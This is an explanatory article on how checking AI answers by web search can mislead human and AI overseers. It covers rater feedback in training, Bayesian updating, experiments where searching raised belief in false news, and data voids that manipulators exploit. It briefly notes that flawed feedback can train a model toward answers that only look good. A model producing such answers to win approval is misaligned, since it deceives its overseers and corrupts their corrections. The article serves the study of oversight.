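# Why checking AI outputs by web search can entrench overseers' errors

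## What does it mean to check an AI's answer by searching the web?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce equally fluent prose whether or not it is true, so people who have to judge their answers are often told to look things up. Web verification means checking a claim by searching the open web for evidence for or against it. This sometimes catches mistakes. But a search can also turn up a page that supports a false claim, and experiments on news stories suggest that searching can leave people believing more falsehoods than before.

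This matters most when the searcher is an overseer. An overseer is a person or AI system whose judgement of an AI output helps decide whether someone accepts it, corrects it, trains the AI on it or counts it in an evaluation.

### Who the overseers are

Some overseers are paid raters, whose labels can be used to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people score or compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback risks rewarding answers that only look good. If a rater misses a false sentence and rates the answer highly, training can make the model write more sentences like it.

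Raters are often not experts in what they rate. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic assess Gemini's answers for truthfulness, among other things. In December 2024 Google told them to rate the parts they understood even when a prompt fell outside their expertise. Google replied, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, that individual ratings do not directly change its algorithms and that it uses them in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. That makes these contractors closer to evaluators, who measure a model, than to trainers. In either role, a rater who doesn't know the subject has little to rely on besides search.

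Professionals who sign off on AI work differ in that their own name is on the result, as when a lawyer files a brief that a chatbot drafted or a doctor approves a summary. Ordinary users have no formal duty to check anything, though some products try to do it for them. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* describes a "Double-check response" button in Gemini that runs Google searches and then colours each statement by how similar it is to what the searches found, which doesn't establish that the statement is true.

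AI judges, which are language models that rate other models' outputs, also often use a search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a grading model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. Humans who assessed the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did.

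### What one laboratory asked its raters to do

Jain and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, an online pool of paid study participants, and selected them for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking. After completing a short tutorial and passing a comprehension quiz, the raters used online research to mark single sentences from Gemini's answers to real users as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. They also rated their confidence on a four-point scale, but the researchers left those ratings out of their analysis.

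A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was accurate, and a claim counted as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. Opinions passed if they were reasonable and widely held. Raters could skip a sentence, but the researchers asked them to try not to. In the first round, individual raters worked without AI help and matched the labels of trained fact-checkers 75.1% of the time.

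Under the rule about contradicting evidence, a claim passes if the search finds nothing either way and the rater follows the rule to the letter. The automatic checker in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) does the opposite, accepting a sentence only when search results support every claim in it. (The paper's human annotators were also encouraged to search when unsure.) A search that finds nothing can therefore lead the rater to accept a false claim or the checker to reject a true one.

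### One check, step by step

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One question was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. The model answered, falsely, that there is normally a fee, and added that the number to dial is 119.

The checker first has to choose a claim. Answers in this benchmark contained 11.3 claims on average, and only about a quarter of all claims directly answered the question. A checker who looks up the emergency number will find that it is right, and may then trust the whole answer more even though a neighbouring sentence is wrong. Some sentences also combine a checkable claim with something a search can't check. The annotation guidelines in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025)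 give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York introduced incentives for renewable energy, "highlighting the broader importance of sustainability". A search can settle whether the incentives exist, but not whether they highlight the importance of sustainability.

The next step is the query, where small choices of wording matter. Niwa and colleagues had a language model write the queries. One example they gave it turns the claim that the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake had a magnitude of 7.6 into a search for the earthquake's name and the word "magnitude". This query leaves out the disputed figure, so the search can return a different one. By contrast, a query in the sample output that Jain and colleagues print for their AI rater, "strawberries good source of vitamin C", more or less repeats the claim. In the ambulance example, a checker who types "ambulance fee Japan"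 has asked for pages about fees.

Search results depend on what is available online and how the search engine ranks it. A data void is a search query for which little or no reliable material exists, so unreliable material fills the results. Niwa and colleagues guarded against bad sources by keeping only results from 1,397 approved domains, including government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. A rater searching the open web has no such filter. Even with the filter, annotators had an average of 9.4 candidate pages per claim but still labelled 29% of claims "not enough information". This was almost always because the pages didn't settle the claim, rather than because the search returned no pages.

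The annotators in this benchmark then read up to ten pages in a fixed order and stopped as soon as they could decide, taking about three minutes per claim. This is a sensible way to save time, but it gives the first plausible page a lot of influence over the verdict. Suppose the first page about ambulances in Japan explains that the hospital may charge for treatment on arrival. A hurried reader could take this as support for the fee claim and never open the government page below it. A page may also be out of date, which matters because the answers to 46% of the benchmark's questions can change over time. Some pages are about a different person or thing with the same name, and annotators for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) were told to disregard such evidence. A reader may also trust a page without knowing who runs it. Lateral reading addresses this problem: the reader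 leaves the page to find out from other sources who is behind it before trusting what it says.

In the ambulance case, the annotators found a page stating that users currently bear no charge, and marked the claim as refuted. Other verdicts are less clear-cut. Under the guidelines, annotators marked a claim that something had *not* happened as supported if no page mentioned it happening. When the three annotators disagreed, a "supported" or "refuted" label overrode "not enough information" because it came with evidence. So one annotator who found an apparently supporting page could override two who thought the evidence was inconclusive. I'd guess this is usually right, since the one who found something may have read further, but a single misread page can decide the label.

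People can also misread what a verdict means. Annotators for *VetScore* (2026), which scores cited answers to veterinary questions, had to judge only whether the cited excerpts supported a claim, and to mark it "yes" even if they suspected the source was wrong. That is a fair way to test citations, but anyone who later reads "yes" as "true" makes an error, even if the annotators did every step of the check correctly.

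Checkers disagree with each other too. Two graduate students who independently labelled the same 200 claims for *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) agreed on 73% of them. When Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims, each with the passage behind the original judgement, both annotators' labels matched the original labels on 94% of the claims. The two studies used different claims, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that much of the disagreement comes from finding different evidence and less from judging the same passage differently.

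### Believing more, discerning better, feeling surer

A web search can change an overseer's mind in several ways that are easy to confuse. The overseer may become more willing to believe claims in general. They may get better at telling true claims from false ones, which is called discernment. They may also become more confident without changing any verdict.

In a hypothetical example, an overseer judges 100 AI answers, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong. Discernment here is the share of right answers the overseer accepts minus the share of wrong answers the overseer accepts.

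| | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | Discernment | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 60 | 10 | 40 points | 75 |
| After, if the overseer only believes more | 69 | 13 | 40 points | 81 |
| After, if the overseer discerns better | 69 | 5 | 72 points | 89 |
| If the overseer accepts everything | 75 | 25 | 0 points | 75 |

In the second row, the overseer has learned nothing about which answers are wrong and accepts three more bad ones than before. Accuracy still rises by six points, because most of the answers are right and the overseer now accepts more of them. In the last row, an overseer who accepts every answer gets the same score as the one who started out with some ability to spot errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether checking works, at least when the AI is usually right.

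The bad cases in the third column are false acceptances, in which an overseer judges a wrong output to be right. Entrenchment, by contrast, occurs when an overseer becomes more confident in a wrong judgement after checking. An overseer who was 60% sure that a wrong answer was right and is 90% sure after searching has become entrenched, but would appear in the same cell of the table both times. Entrenchment can also happen with wrong rejections, if an overseer doubts a correct answer and then finds a page that disputes it.

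Researchers can detect entrenchment only if they record confidence separately from the verdict, both before and after the search. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) did this with a probability slider in *Confirmation bias*, a study of people researching an AI's answers. Most rating work keeps only the label, which doesn't distinguish an overseer who is barely convinced, and might still skip the item or ask a colleague, from one who is certain and has no reason to.

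### How much a supporting page should count

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to work out how far a search result should move an overseer. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the search = odds before the search × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here, the evidence is corroboration, which means that a check finds a source that agrees with the claim.

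As an illustration, suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, as the model in the study by Recchia and colleagues was. The odds that any one answer is right are then 3 to 1. Suppose also that a search finds a supporting page for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so finding a supporting page raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

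Finding a supporting page therefore raises the probability that an answer is right by about seven percentage points. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 are right, and 675 of those get a supporting page. The other 250 are wrong, and most of them, 150, get one too. Even an overseer who reasons perfectly will become more confident in those 150 wrong answers, so errors can become entrenched without any bias or carelessness if searches turn up support for false claims fairly often.

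In this example, finding no supporting page is the more informative result. 75 right answers and 100 wrong ones lack such a page, so an overseer who finds none should lower their confidence that the answer is right from 75% to about 43%. A rule that passes any claim without contradicting evidence would ignore this signal. How good the signal is in practice depends on how thorough the search was. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two annotators reviewed the verdicts of an automatic search-based checker. Among the claims on which they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

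The value of corroboration depends mostly on how rarely false claims get it. If only 10% of false claims turned up a supporting page, the ratio would be 9, and finding such a page would raise the overseer's confidence to about 96%. An overseer who assumes a ratio of 9 when it is really 1.5 will feel 96% sure of all 825 supported answers, even though 18% of them are wrong.

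## Does searching make people more likely to believe false claims?

It can. The main evidence is *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), which reports five experiments where Americans judged news articles with and without searching the web. In all five, searching made people more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. It often made them more likely to believe true articles too, so it's less clear that their judgement got worse. In experiments on some other kinds of claim, searching helped.

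### How the experiments worked

People are most likely to read a false story before fact-checking sites have covered it, when it is harder to look up. Aslett and colleagues therefore mostly used new articles. Each day they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of five groups of websites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no clear politics. Because they followed this fixed rule, they couldn't choose articles that suited their hypothesis. In four of the five studies, participants read the articles on their original sites within two or three days of publication.

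Six professional fact-checkers from leading news organisations gave each article's central claim one of three verdicts: true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The most common verdict became the article's label. "Misleading" covered claims that misrepresented evidence, took it out of context or left some of it out. Participants chose from the same three options and also rated how true each article was on a seven-point scale.

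The researchers told searchers to look for evidence for or against the claim from someone other than the article's author, and to use the best evidence they could find. If searchers found nothing from a source they trusted, they were to look for the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". That could have steered people towards bad pages, but the effects were similar in a sixth experiment that left out some of the instructions.

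### The five studies

For study 1, which began in November 2019, the survey firm Qualtrics recruited 3,006 people living in the United States. The researchers encouraged a random half or so to search before judging each of three articles, and gave the others no such prompt. Searching raised the probability that someone rated a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points. The paper also gives this as a 19% increase, which implies that belief in these articles rose from about 30% to about 36%. (The research centre behind the study summarises the overall result as an increase of approximately 20 percent, which is also a relative figure.)

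Study 2 compared each person's judgment of a new article before and after searching, with the first judgment made without being prompted to search. This is a harder test in one respect, because people have to abandon an answer they have just given. Among the 1,010 people who saw a false or misleading article, the share who rated it as true still rose by 7.1 percentage points after searching. Of those who had first correctly rated the article as false or misleading, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had first rated it as true switched to "false or misleading".

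Study 3 tested whether searching had raised belief in the false and misleading articles because nobody had debunked them yet. New participants judged the same articles three to five months after publication, in the same before-and-after design. Belief in the false and misleading articles still rose by 6.6 points among the 982 people who judged one, almost as much as when the articles were new.

Study 4 looked at a subject that reliable outlets were covering heavily. In May and June 2020, 386 people judged a popular false or misleading article about Covid-19 before and after searching. Belief rose by 6.7 points.

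In the second half of 2021, the researchers recruited 1,677 people for study 5 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. As in study 1, they compared two randomly assigned groups. This time the searchers had to use Google, and a browser extension recorded what they found. Belief in false and misleading articles was 10.7 points higher among searchers. Aslett and colleagues suspect this effect is larger because they could check that people had searched before paying them in full.

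The table shows how searching changed the percentage of articles that participants rated as true.

| Study | Comparison | False or misleading articles | All true articles | True, mainstream source | True, low-quality source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between people | +5.7 | +7.2 | +4.5 | +10.5 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1* | −2.4* | +8.1 |
| 3 | Same people, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | No clear effect* | +11.5 |
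| 4 | Same people, Covid-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0* | No clear effect* | +8.5 |
| 5 | Between people, Google only | +10.7 | +15.0 | +9.1 | +23.0 |

*Not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Did people's judgement get worse?

The third and fourth columns suggest that the effect was partly a general rise in belief. People who search tend to find something that agrees with the article, and they become more willing to accept it whether or not it's true.

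Subtracting the third column from the fourth gives the change in discernment. In the two studies that compared separate groups, discernment rose slightly, by 1.5 points in study 1 and 4.3 in study 5. In the three before-and-after studies, it fell by 5.0, 1.9 and 3.7 points. These figures are rough because each combines two uncertain estimates, but they don't support the simple claim that searching makes people worse at telling true news from false.

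The result changes again when the articles are split by source. Belief in true mainstream articles had less room to rise, because between 65% and 80% of the people who hadn't searched already rated them as true. *Do Your Own Research*, the preprint of the Nature paper, notes that all but two of the false articles came from low-quality sources. A fairer comparison is therefore between true and false articles from low-quality sources, and there searching raised belief in the true articles more than in the false ones in all five studies. The gap was 1.0 point in study 2 and 12.3 points in study 5. The split by source was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it suggests that when the publisher's name gave readers little help, searching somewhat improved their discernment while also leading them to accept more false articles.

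This like-for-like comparison may be more relevant to someone overseeing an AI. Readers can infer a lot from a newspaper's reputation before they search, whereas a chatbot's right and wrong answers come from the same source. But better discernment doesn't undo the harm of accepting more false claims. If the overseer's job is mainly to catch errors, a check that lets more of them through can be bad even if it also keeps the overseer from rejecting many correct answers.

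Some interventions do improve discernment without making people more likely to believe claims in general. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested briefings rather than searching. On a seven-point scale, people who received the full briefing rated false claims at 2.80 on average, compared with 3.03 for those who received none. Ratings of true claims barely differed.

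Knowing an article's source can also have this selective effect. In *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) showed some readers the full text of an article with its source and others the text alone. Knowing the source lowered belief in articles from low-quality outlets by 7 points and raised belief in mainstream ones by about 4. Encouraging people to search raised belief in both true articles (by 7.1 points) and false ones (by 5.9). These search results are so close to those of study 1 that the two papers probably share data, so the results shouldn't count as a replication.

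The paper also reports that searching had no detectable effect on how often people correctly called a false article false. If "true" verdicts rose while "false" verdicts stayed about the same, most of the people who switched to "true" must have been people who would otherwise have answered "could not determine". For an overseer, that would mean accepting a false claim they would otherwise have left undecided.

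Political wishful thinking doesn't seem to explain the rise. In the same paper, searching increased belief in false articles by 9 points among people whose politics matched the article's and by 12 points among people whose politics didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

### How well the result holds up

The labels give one reason for doubt, because the fact-checkers often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An earlier version of *Do Your Own Research* reports that they were unanimous on just over 45% of the articles in study 1. Some articles labelled "false or misleading" may therefore have been true, and people who came to believe those articles after searching would have been learning something true.

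Mislabelling could have inflated the effect but probably didn't create it. Suppose searching had no effect on belief in articles that really were false, and affected belief in mislabelled articles as it did belief in other true articles from low-quality sources. To produce the 5.7-point rise in study 1, 54% of the "false or misleading" labels would then have to be wrong. The figures for the other studies range from 47% to 88%. That seems like too many mistakes for a panel of professionals whose majority view set the label, even with only moderate agreement among them.

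Aslett and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only the false and misleading articles that would keep that label if any one fact-checker changed their mind. The effects were in the same direction, but on the true-or-false measure they were no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies tested. Some loss of significance is expected with fewer articles, but the effect also appeared to weaken as fact-checkers agreed more strongly that an article was false. Searching seems to do most harm on claims that professionals find hard to judge, presumably including some that present accurate facts in a misleading way, and it may do less harm on plain factual errors.

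Everyone in studies 2 to 4 searched before giving their second verdict, so those studies can't separate the effect of searching from that of thinking again. Random assignment solves this problem in studies 1 and 5, but in study 5, 62% of the searchers dropped out, compared with 20% of the control group. The researchers attribute this to the searchers' browser extension, which switched itself off if people left a results page within five seconds. They found no meaningful differences in measured characteristics between the people who finished in each group, but the groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Study 1 had a much smaller gap in dropout (58% against 51% after consent), so its estimate of 5.7 points is safer than study 5's 10.7.

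Study 1 isn't decisive on its own either, because its effect on "true" verdicts was significant but its effect on the seven-point scale wasn't. Study 5 had the same pattern, although it also found a significant rise on a separate four-point scale. The case rests more on the agreement among the five studies than on any one of them. It helps that the researchers registered their prediction before running study 1, and that the statistical model they registered gives stronger results than the one they published.

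### Would it happen outside the experiment?

Participants in these experiments judged articles they were given, whereas ordinary readers choose what to check and may choose differently. Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, offered people ready-made fact-checks and found that they were less likely to want one if they already knew of the story or thought its truth was easy to judge. Paying people for accuracy didn't increase checking. Searches prompted by real doubt might lead to more accurate judgments than searches prompted by a survey, but Aslett and colleagues found no sign of this. In their control groups, people who searched without encouragement were also more likely to believe false articles. This is weak evidence, because people who decide to search may differ from those who don't.

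The participants' lack of choice over which claims to check matters less when the results are applied to paid raters, who don't pick their claims either. A larger limitation is that popular articles from disreputable websites differ from the mistakes a chatbot makes.

Search engines have also changed since the last of these experiments ended in November 2021, and many now show AI-written answers with their results. Aslett and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period they studied. A new experiment might find a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

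A search for direct replications or published rebuttals from 2024 to 2026 found none. The closest follow-up is *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025), in which 200 Americans each received one recent misleading article and a search tool built on Microsoft's Bing. After searching, 59.2% correctly identified the article as false, 31.3% believed it and the rest couldn't decide. The study can't show whether searching raised or lowered the share who believed the article, because every participant had the search tool. It also used only four articles, all of them misleading, so it doesn't measure how well people tell true articles from false ones.

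Elsweiler and colleagues also reanalysed the searches from study 5 and concluded that how people search matters more than whether they search. That would help explain why other experiments have had different results.

### Studies in which searching helped

The clearest contrary result comes from Japan. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, studied the widespread false claim that Zainichi Koreans (long-term Korean residents of Japan) make up more than 20% of people on welfare. According to government figures, the share is about 1.7%.

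In their first experiment, run in 2015, one group looked up the welfare claim while a control group looked up an unrelated claim about online shopping. Participants had to spend five to ten minutes on the task. Afterwards, 37.9% of the control group believed the welfare claim, compared with 25.6% of those who had looked it up. The second experiment, with 2,189 people in 2017, found a smaller drop of 6.9 percentage points under the same instructions.

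The researchers had expected searching to strengthen the belief among people already inclined to hold it, whom they identified by their dislike of South Korea, but searching weakened it. In the first experiment, they estimated from a fitted model that 50% of people with colder feelings towards South Korea held the belief without searching, compared with 26% with searching. Among people with warmer feelings, the estimate stayed at roughly 23% to 25%. Searching brought the two groups to about the same level, but about a quarter of each still believed a figure more than ten times too high.

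In the second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues asked some participants to look for information that was as agreeable as possible. Belief fell by 14.7 points in this group, more than in any other, although the instruction might have been expected to encourage confirmation bias. The instruction may not have worked as intended, since "agreeable" is vague, and the researchers say that methods for inducing this kind of goal need improvement. Still, nothing in either experiment suggests that people mainly found what they wanted to find. Most participants named a neutral, fact-based page as the most informative one they had read.

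People who looked up the claim also came away feeling slightly colder towards Koreans, even though fewer of them believed it. The researchers think this is because searchers came across so much hostile material while looking for the facts. In the second experiment, people who named a hostile page as the most informative were more likely to have started believing the claim than to have stopped.

These experiments tested only one false claim, a limitation similar to that of the headline result from Aslett and colleagues. Belief in the welfare claim would also have fallen if searching had made people more sceptical of everything. A study must include both true and false claims to show whether searching makes people more sceptical in general or better at telling true claims from false ones.

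*Empowering social media users* (Tu, 2024) included both true and false news in an experiment with 636 people. After taking steps to verify news posts, participants rated true news as more accurate than before and false news as less accurate. This improvement in discernment conflicts more directly with Aslett and colleagues' before-and-after studies, in which belief in false news went up. Unlike in those studies, some of Tu's participants received a fact-checking guide, which made them more likely to verify posts and more sceptical of news posts generally. The improvement is therefore partly evidence for guided checking, not just for searching. Like studies 2 to 4, Tu's experiment also compared the same people's ratings before and after checking, so second thoughts may account for some of the change.

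The evidence on health claims is more mixed. *User-Driven Fact-Checking Behavior, Motivational Barriers and Expertise Asymmetry in Health Communication* (Artemenko, Koltsova and Terpilovskii, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,843 people, in which participants who put more effort into checking statements classified them more accurately. The researchers didn't randomly assign effort, so careful people may have both checked more and judged better. Media professionals gained more from checking than laypeople did, while the results for medical professionals were inconsistent. If that pattern holds, skill at checking may matter as much as knowledge of the subject.

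Searching may have helped in some cases and hurt in others because some false claims are easier to find contradicted online. The welfare claim is about a single number, and an official statistic contradicts it. A popular story from an obscure website may have nothing comparable to contradict it, and other sites may repeat it. Time alone doesn't seem to fix this, since the effect in study 3 persisted for months. Heavy coverage of the general subject doesn't seem to fix it either, since the effect also appeared for Covid-19, and there can be many reliable pages about a topic without any that address a particular false claim.

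*Iranian scientists and French showers*, a study in which people fact-checked tweets together, gives a small example of beliefs following the available evidence. At first, 63% of participants doubted a tweet about Iranian scientists. Supporting evidence was easy to find, and opinions of the tweet broadly shifted to match it. Across the study's tweets, 25% to 57% of participants became more sceptical after discussion. Checking and changes of mind were less straightforward for tweets that touched on people's cultural identity.

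## Why do searches return support for false claims?

Search engines return pages that match a query, and the pages that best match the wording of a false claim are often ones that repeat it. People who know the claim is wrong may never have written about it, or may have used different words. Someone who looks it up can then find several pages that repeat the claim and none that dispute it. The results depend heavily on the wording of the query, which is a problem for anyone checking an AI's answer, because the easiest query to type is the AI's own sentence.

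### How people exploit data voids

In 2016, Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the researcher danah boyd noticed people trying to take over search terms that hardly anyone used. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups were surrounding obscure phrases with their own material, so that a curious searcher would find a whole collection of it. Golebiewski called the gaps they exploited "data voids". Search engines at the time were built, boyd writes, to "return something, anything", and they never indicated that there wasn't enough information.

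Common searches are much harder to take over than rare ones. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, note that a search engine has far more pages to choose from for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving". It also learns from what earlier searchers did, and it has little of that data for rare queries. When there are few good pages, poor ones rank near the top, and most people look no further. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to the second page of results.

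Their example of an easy target is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. The first page of search results for it was mostly automatically generated pages from weather, property and directory sites. Anyone who knew a little about search rankings could probably have reached that first page by writing a few pages about the community. They would then only have needed to give people a reason to search for the name, perhaps by mentioning it on talk radio or in a Wikipedia entry.

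Reaching the top of search results is easier still for a phrase that nobody has used before. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a 2004 contest in which the organisers made up the phrase "nigritude ultramarine" and challenged people to reach the top of Google's results for it. The blogger Anil Dash won with a single post that he asked his readers to link to, and the post was still the top result fifteen years later.

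### Five ways a void can arise

Golebiewski and boyd distinguish five types of data void in the 2019 edition of their report. The examples in the table follow *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020), except that "crisis actor" replaces the paper's example of a strategic new term.

| Type | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Many people suddenly search for a name that few pages mention | "Sutherland Springs", after a mass shooting there |
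| Strategic new terms | Manipulators build up pages around a phrase, then get others to use it | "Crisis actor" |
| Outdated terms | Reliable writers drop a term that people still search for | "Social justice warriors" |
| Fragmented concepts | Different terms for related things lead to separate sets of pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" |
| Problematic queries | A disturbing question keeps returning bad pages until someone writes better ones | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

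In November 2017, a gunman attacked a Baptist church in the small Texas town of Sutherland Springs. Within hours, people posted messages on Twitter and Reddit that falsely linked the town, and then the gunman, to the far-left movement Antifa. They chose those sites because search engines displayed posts from them prominently when little else was available. They also used fake accounts to ask journalists leading questions. Newsweek then covered the rumour under a headline that called Antifa responsible "according to far-right media". Search results cut off the end of the headline, so a well-known news magazine could appear to confirm the rumour to anyone checking it.

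The term "crisis actor" originally meant someone who plays a victim in emergency training. After the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, conspiracy theorists used it to accuse real victims of faking attacks, and for years they produced almost all the material about it. In 2018, CNN interviewed David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, so that he could deny being a crisis actor. Searches for the term soared. According to Golebiewski and boyd, as quoted by Nieman Lab, conspiracy material came first in nearly every search until debunking videos began to overtake it.

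Reliable coverage tends to fill a void eventually, but it can arrive too late. EC and colleagues compared when people searched with when news stories appeared. During the 2020 Iowa caucuses, several large outlets addressed the rumour of vote-rigging as searches were rising. After Sutherland Springs, the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story hours or days after interest had died down, although some smaller outlets were faster. Search engines can do little about this delay because they can't promote reliable pages that don't exist yet.

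Most AI answers aren't about events that manipulators care about, but voids can also form without manipulation. *Data Voids* gives the example of image searches for "CEO", which returned mostly pictures of white men because of who ran companies, how stock-photo agencies labelled pictures and what people clicked on. Some quantitative evidence also links a thin supply of information to poor quality. *How to detect information voids using longitudinal data from social media* compares demand for information about Covid-19 vaccines with the supply from news outlets and social media, and finds that voids coincided with less credible content and more misinformation.

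### What people found when they checked news articles

The best record of individual searches is the browser logs from study 5 by Aslett and colleagues, which list the top ten Google results that people saw while checking an article. The researchers called a news site unreliable if NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, scored it below 60. Of the people checking a false or misleading article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those checking a true one.

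An unreliable site in the results was therefore about two and a half times as common for false articles as for true ones. In principle that makes it a warning sign. A searcher who recognised the site as unreliable could reasonably become more doubtful of the claim, while one who took it at face value would count it as support. (Lateral reading aims to help with exactly this.)

The wording of a query strongly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. About 9% of queries were the article's exact headline or web address. When the article was false or misleading, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arose because the search found the original article again. With that article excluded, the figures were 57% and 18%.

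Searches that copied a headline mostly returned unreliable pages, even without counting the original article. Aslett and colleagues give several likely reasons. Low-quality outlets often reuse each other's stories and use distinctive phrases that other outlets avoid. Professional fact-checkers never look at most false stories, and their verdicts on the rest may come days or weeks later. Five sites that carry the same story may look like five confirmations even if they all copied it from one source.

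Adding a single word to a query can be enough to bring up unreliable sites. One of the false or misleading articles in study 5 had a headline warning that the United States faced "engineered famine" because of Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Reliable outlets write about famine, but they have little reason to call it engineered. Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that included "famine" without "engineered" in front of it. The researchers picked this one article as an illustration, so the contrast is probably sharper than usual.

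Copied headlines are only part of the problem. If the 9% of queries that copied a headline returned unreliable sites 77% of the time, and the other 91% did so 21% of the time, copied queries made up only about a quarter of those that turned up an unreliable site. The rest came from people who had written something else, though some of them had presumably borrowed a telling phrase, as the people who typed "engineered famine" did.

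The exposure figures may also be too low. Elsweiler and colleagues report that only about 30% of the pages in the logs had a NewsGuard score, and the unrated pages could have been reliable or unreliable.

### Do bad results cause false beliefs?

In study 5, belief in false articles rose mainly among people who saw poor search results. Compared with people who hadn't searched, people were more likely to believe a false article if at least 10% of their links came from unreliable sites, but not if they saw only highly rated sites. When the researchers divided all the searches into quarters by the average quality of the news sites, belief rose in the bottom two quarters and showed no clear change in the top two.

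This pattern fits the idea that bad results mislead people, but it is a correlation. Aslett and colleagues randomly assigned whether people searched, but not the quality of the results they saw, which depended partly on the query each person chose. People with lower digital literacy, for example, were more likely to paste in the headline, and they might have believed more false articles whatever Google had shown them.

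People whose searches returned reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched, but there was no sign that they were less likely to believe it. The reliable sites seem to have kept searching from doing harm without correcting anyone's beliefs.

Experiments that randomly assign the search terms give better evidence of cause. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In six of them, 1,658 people searched Google for one of two opposite phrases, assigned at random, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The groups should therefore have had similar opinions beforehand. Afterwards, their opinions differed in the direction of the assigned phrase on all six topics. The effects ranged from small, for crime rates, to very large,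 for nuclear energy.

To test whether the search terms themselves influenced beliefs, the researchers gave 251 people different terms about caffeine but secretly showed everyone the same results. The groups' beliefs didn't differ, so the results must have changed people's minds in the main experiments.

The effect extended to a small real decision. Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had looked up benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had looked up risks.

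### How beliefs get into the query

Leung and Urminsky find that people tend to word their own queries in ways that lean towards what they already think. A person who suspects that caffeine is harmful is somewhat more likely to search for its dangers. The search engine then returns the pages most relevant to that query, which are mostly about dangers, and the person keeps their view, a pattern called the "narrow search effect".

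People's beliefs are only fairly weakly linked to how they word their searches. Across six topics, between 9% and 34% of search terms leaned in one direction, and the correlation between belief and wording was between 0.13 and 0.24. It was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had chosen their term to confirm a belief, and excluding them hardly changed the result, so a query can lean one way even when the person who wrote it is sincerely curious. These findings fit those of Kobayashi and colleagues in Japan.

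Getting people to correct for this themselves had mixed results. In a small experiment with 130 people, those who made a second search stayed as close to their original beliefs as those who searched once. It worked better to prompt people to think about how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. When participants did this before searching for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, the gap in belief between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks roughly halved, from 1.7 points to 0.9. Leung and Urminsky call the benefit of such prompts limited. That seems a little harsh on this one, although people had to think about the opposite search before they began.

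A search engine can change the results without any effort from the searcher. In one experiment, 770 people wrote their own queries about age and thinking ability. The researchers' search engine showed some people the normal results and others a mixture of pages with positive and negative views of ageing. People who saw the mixture ended up with more positive beliefs than those who saw the normal results (3.88 against 3.28), and they rated the results as equally useful and relevant.

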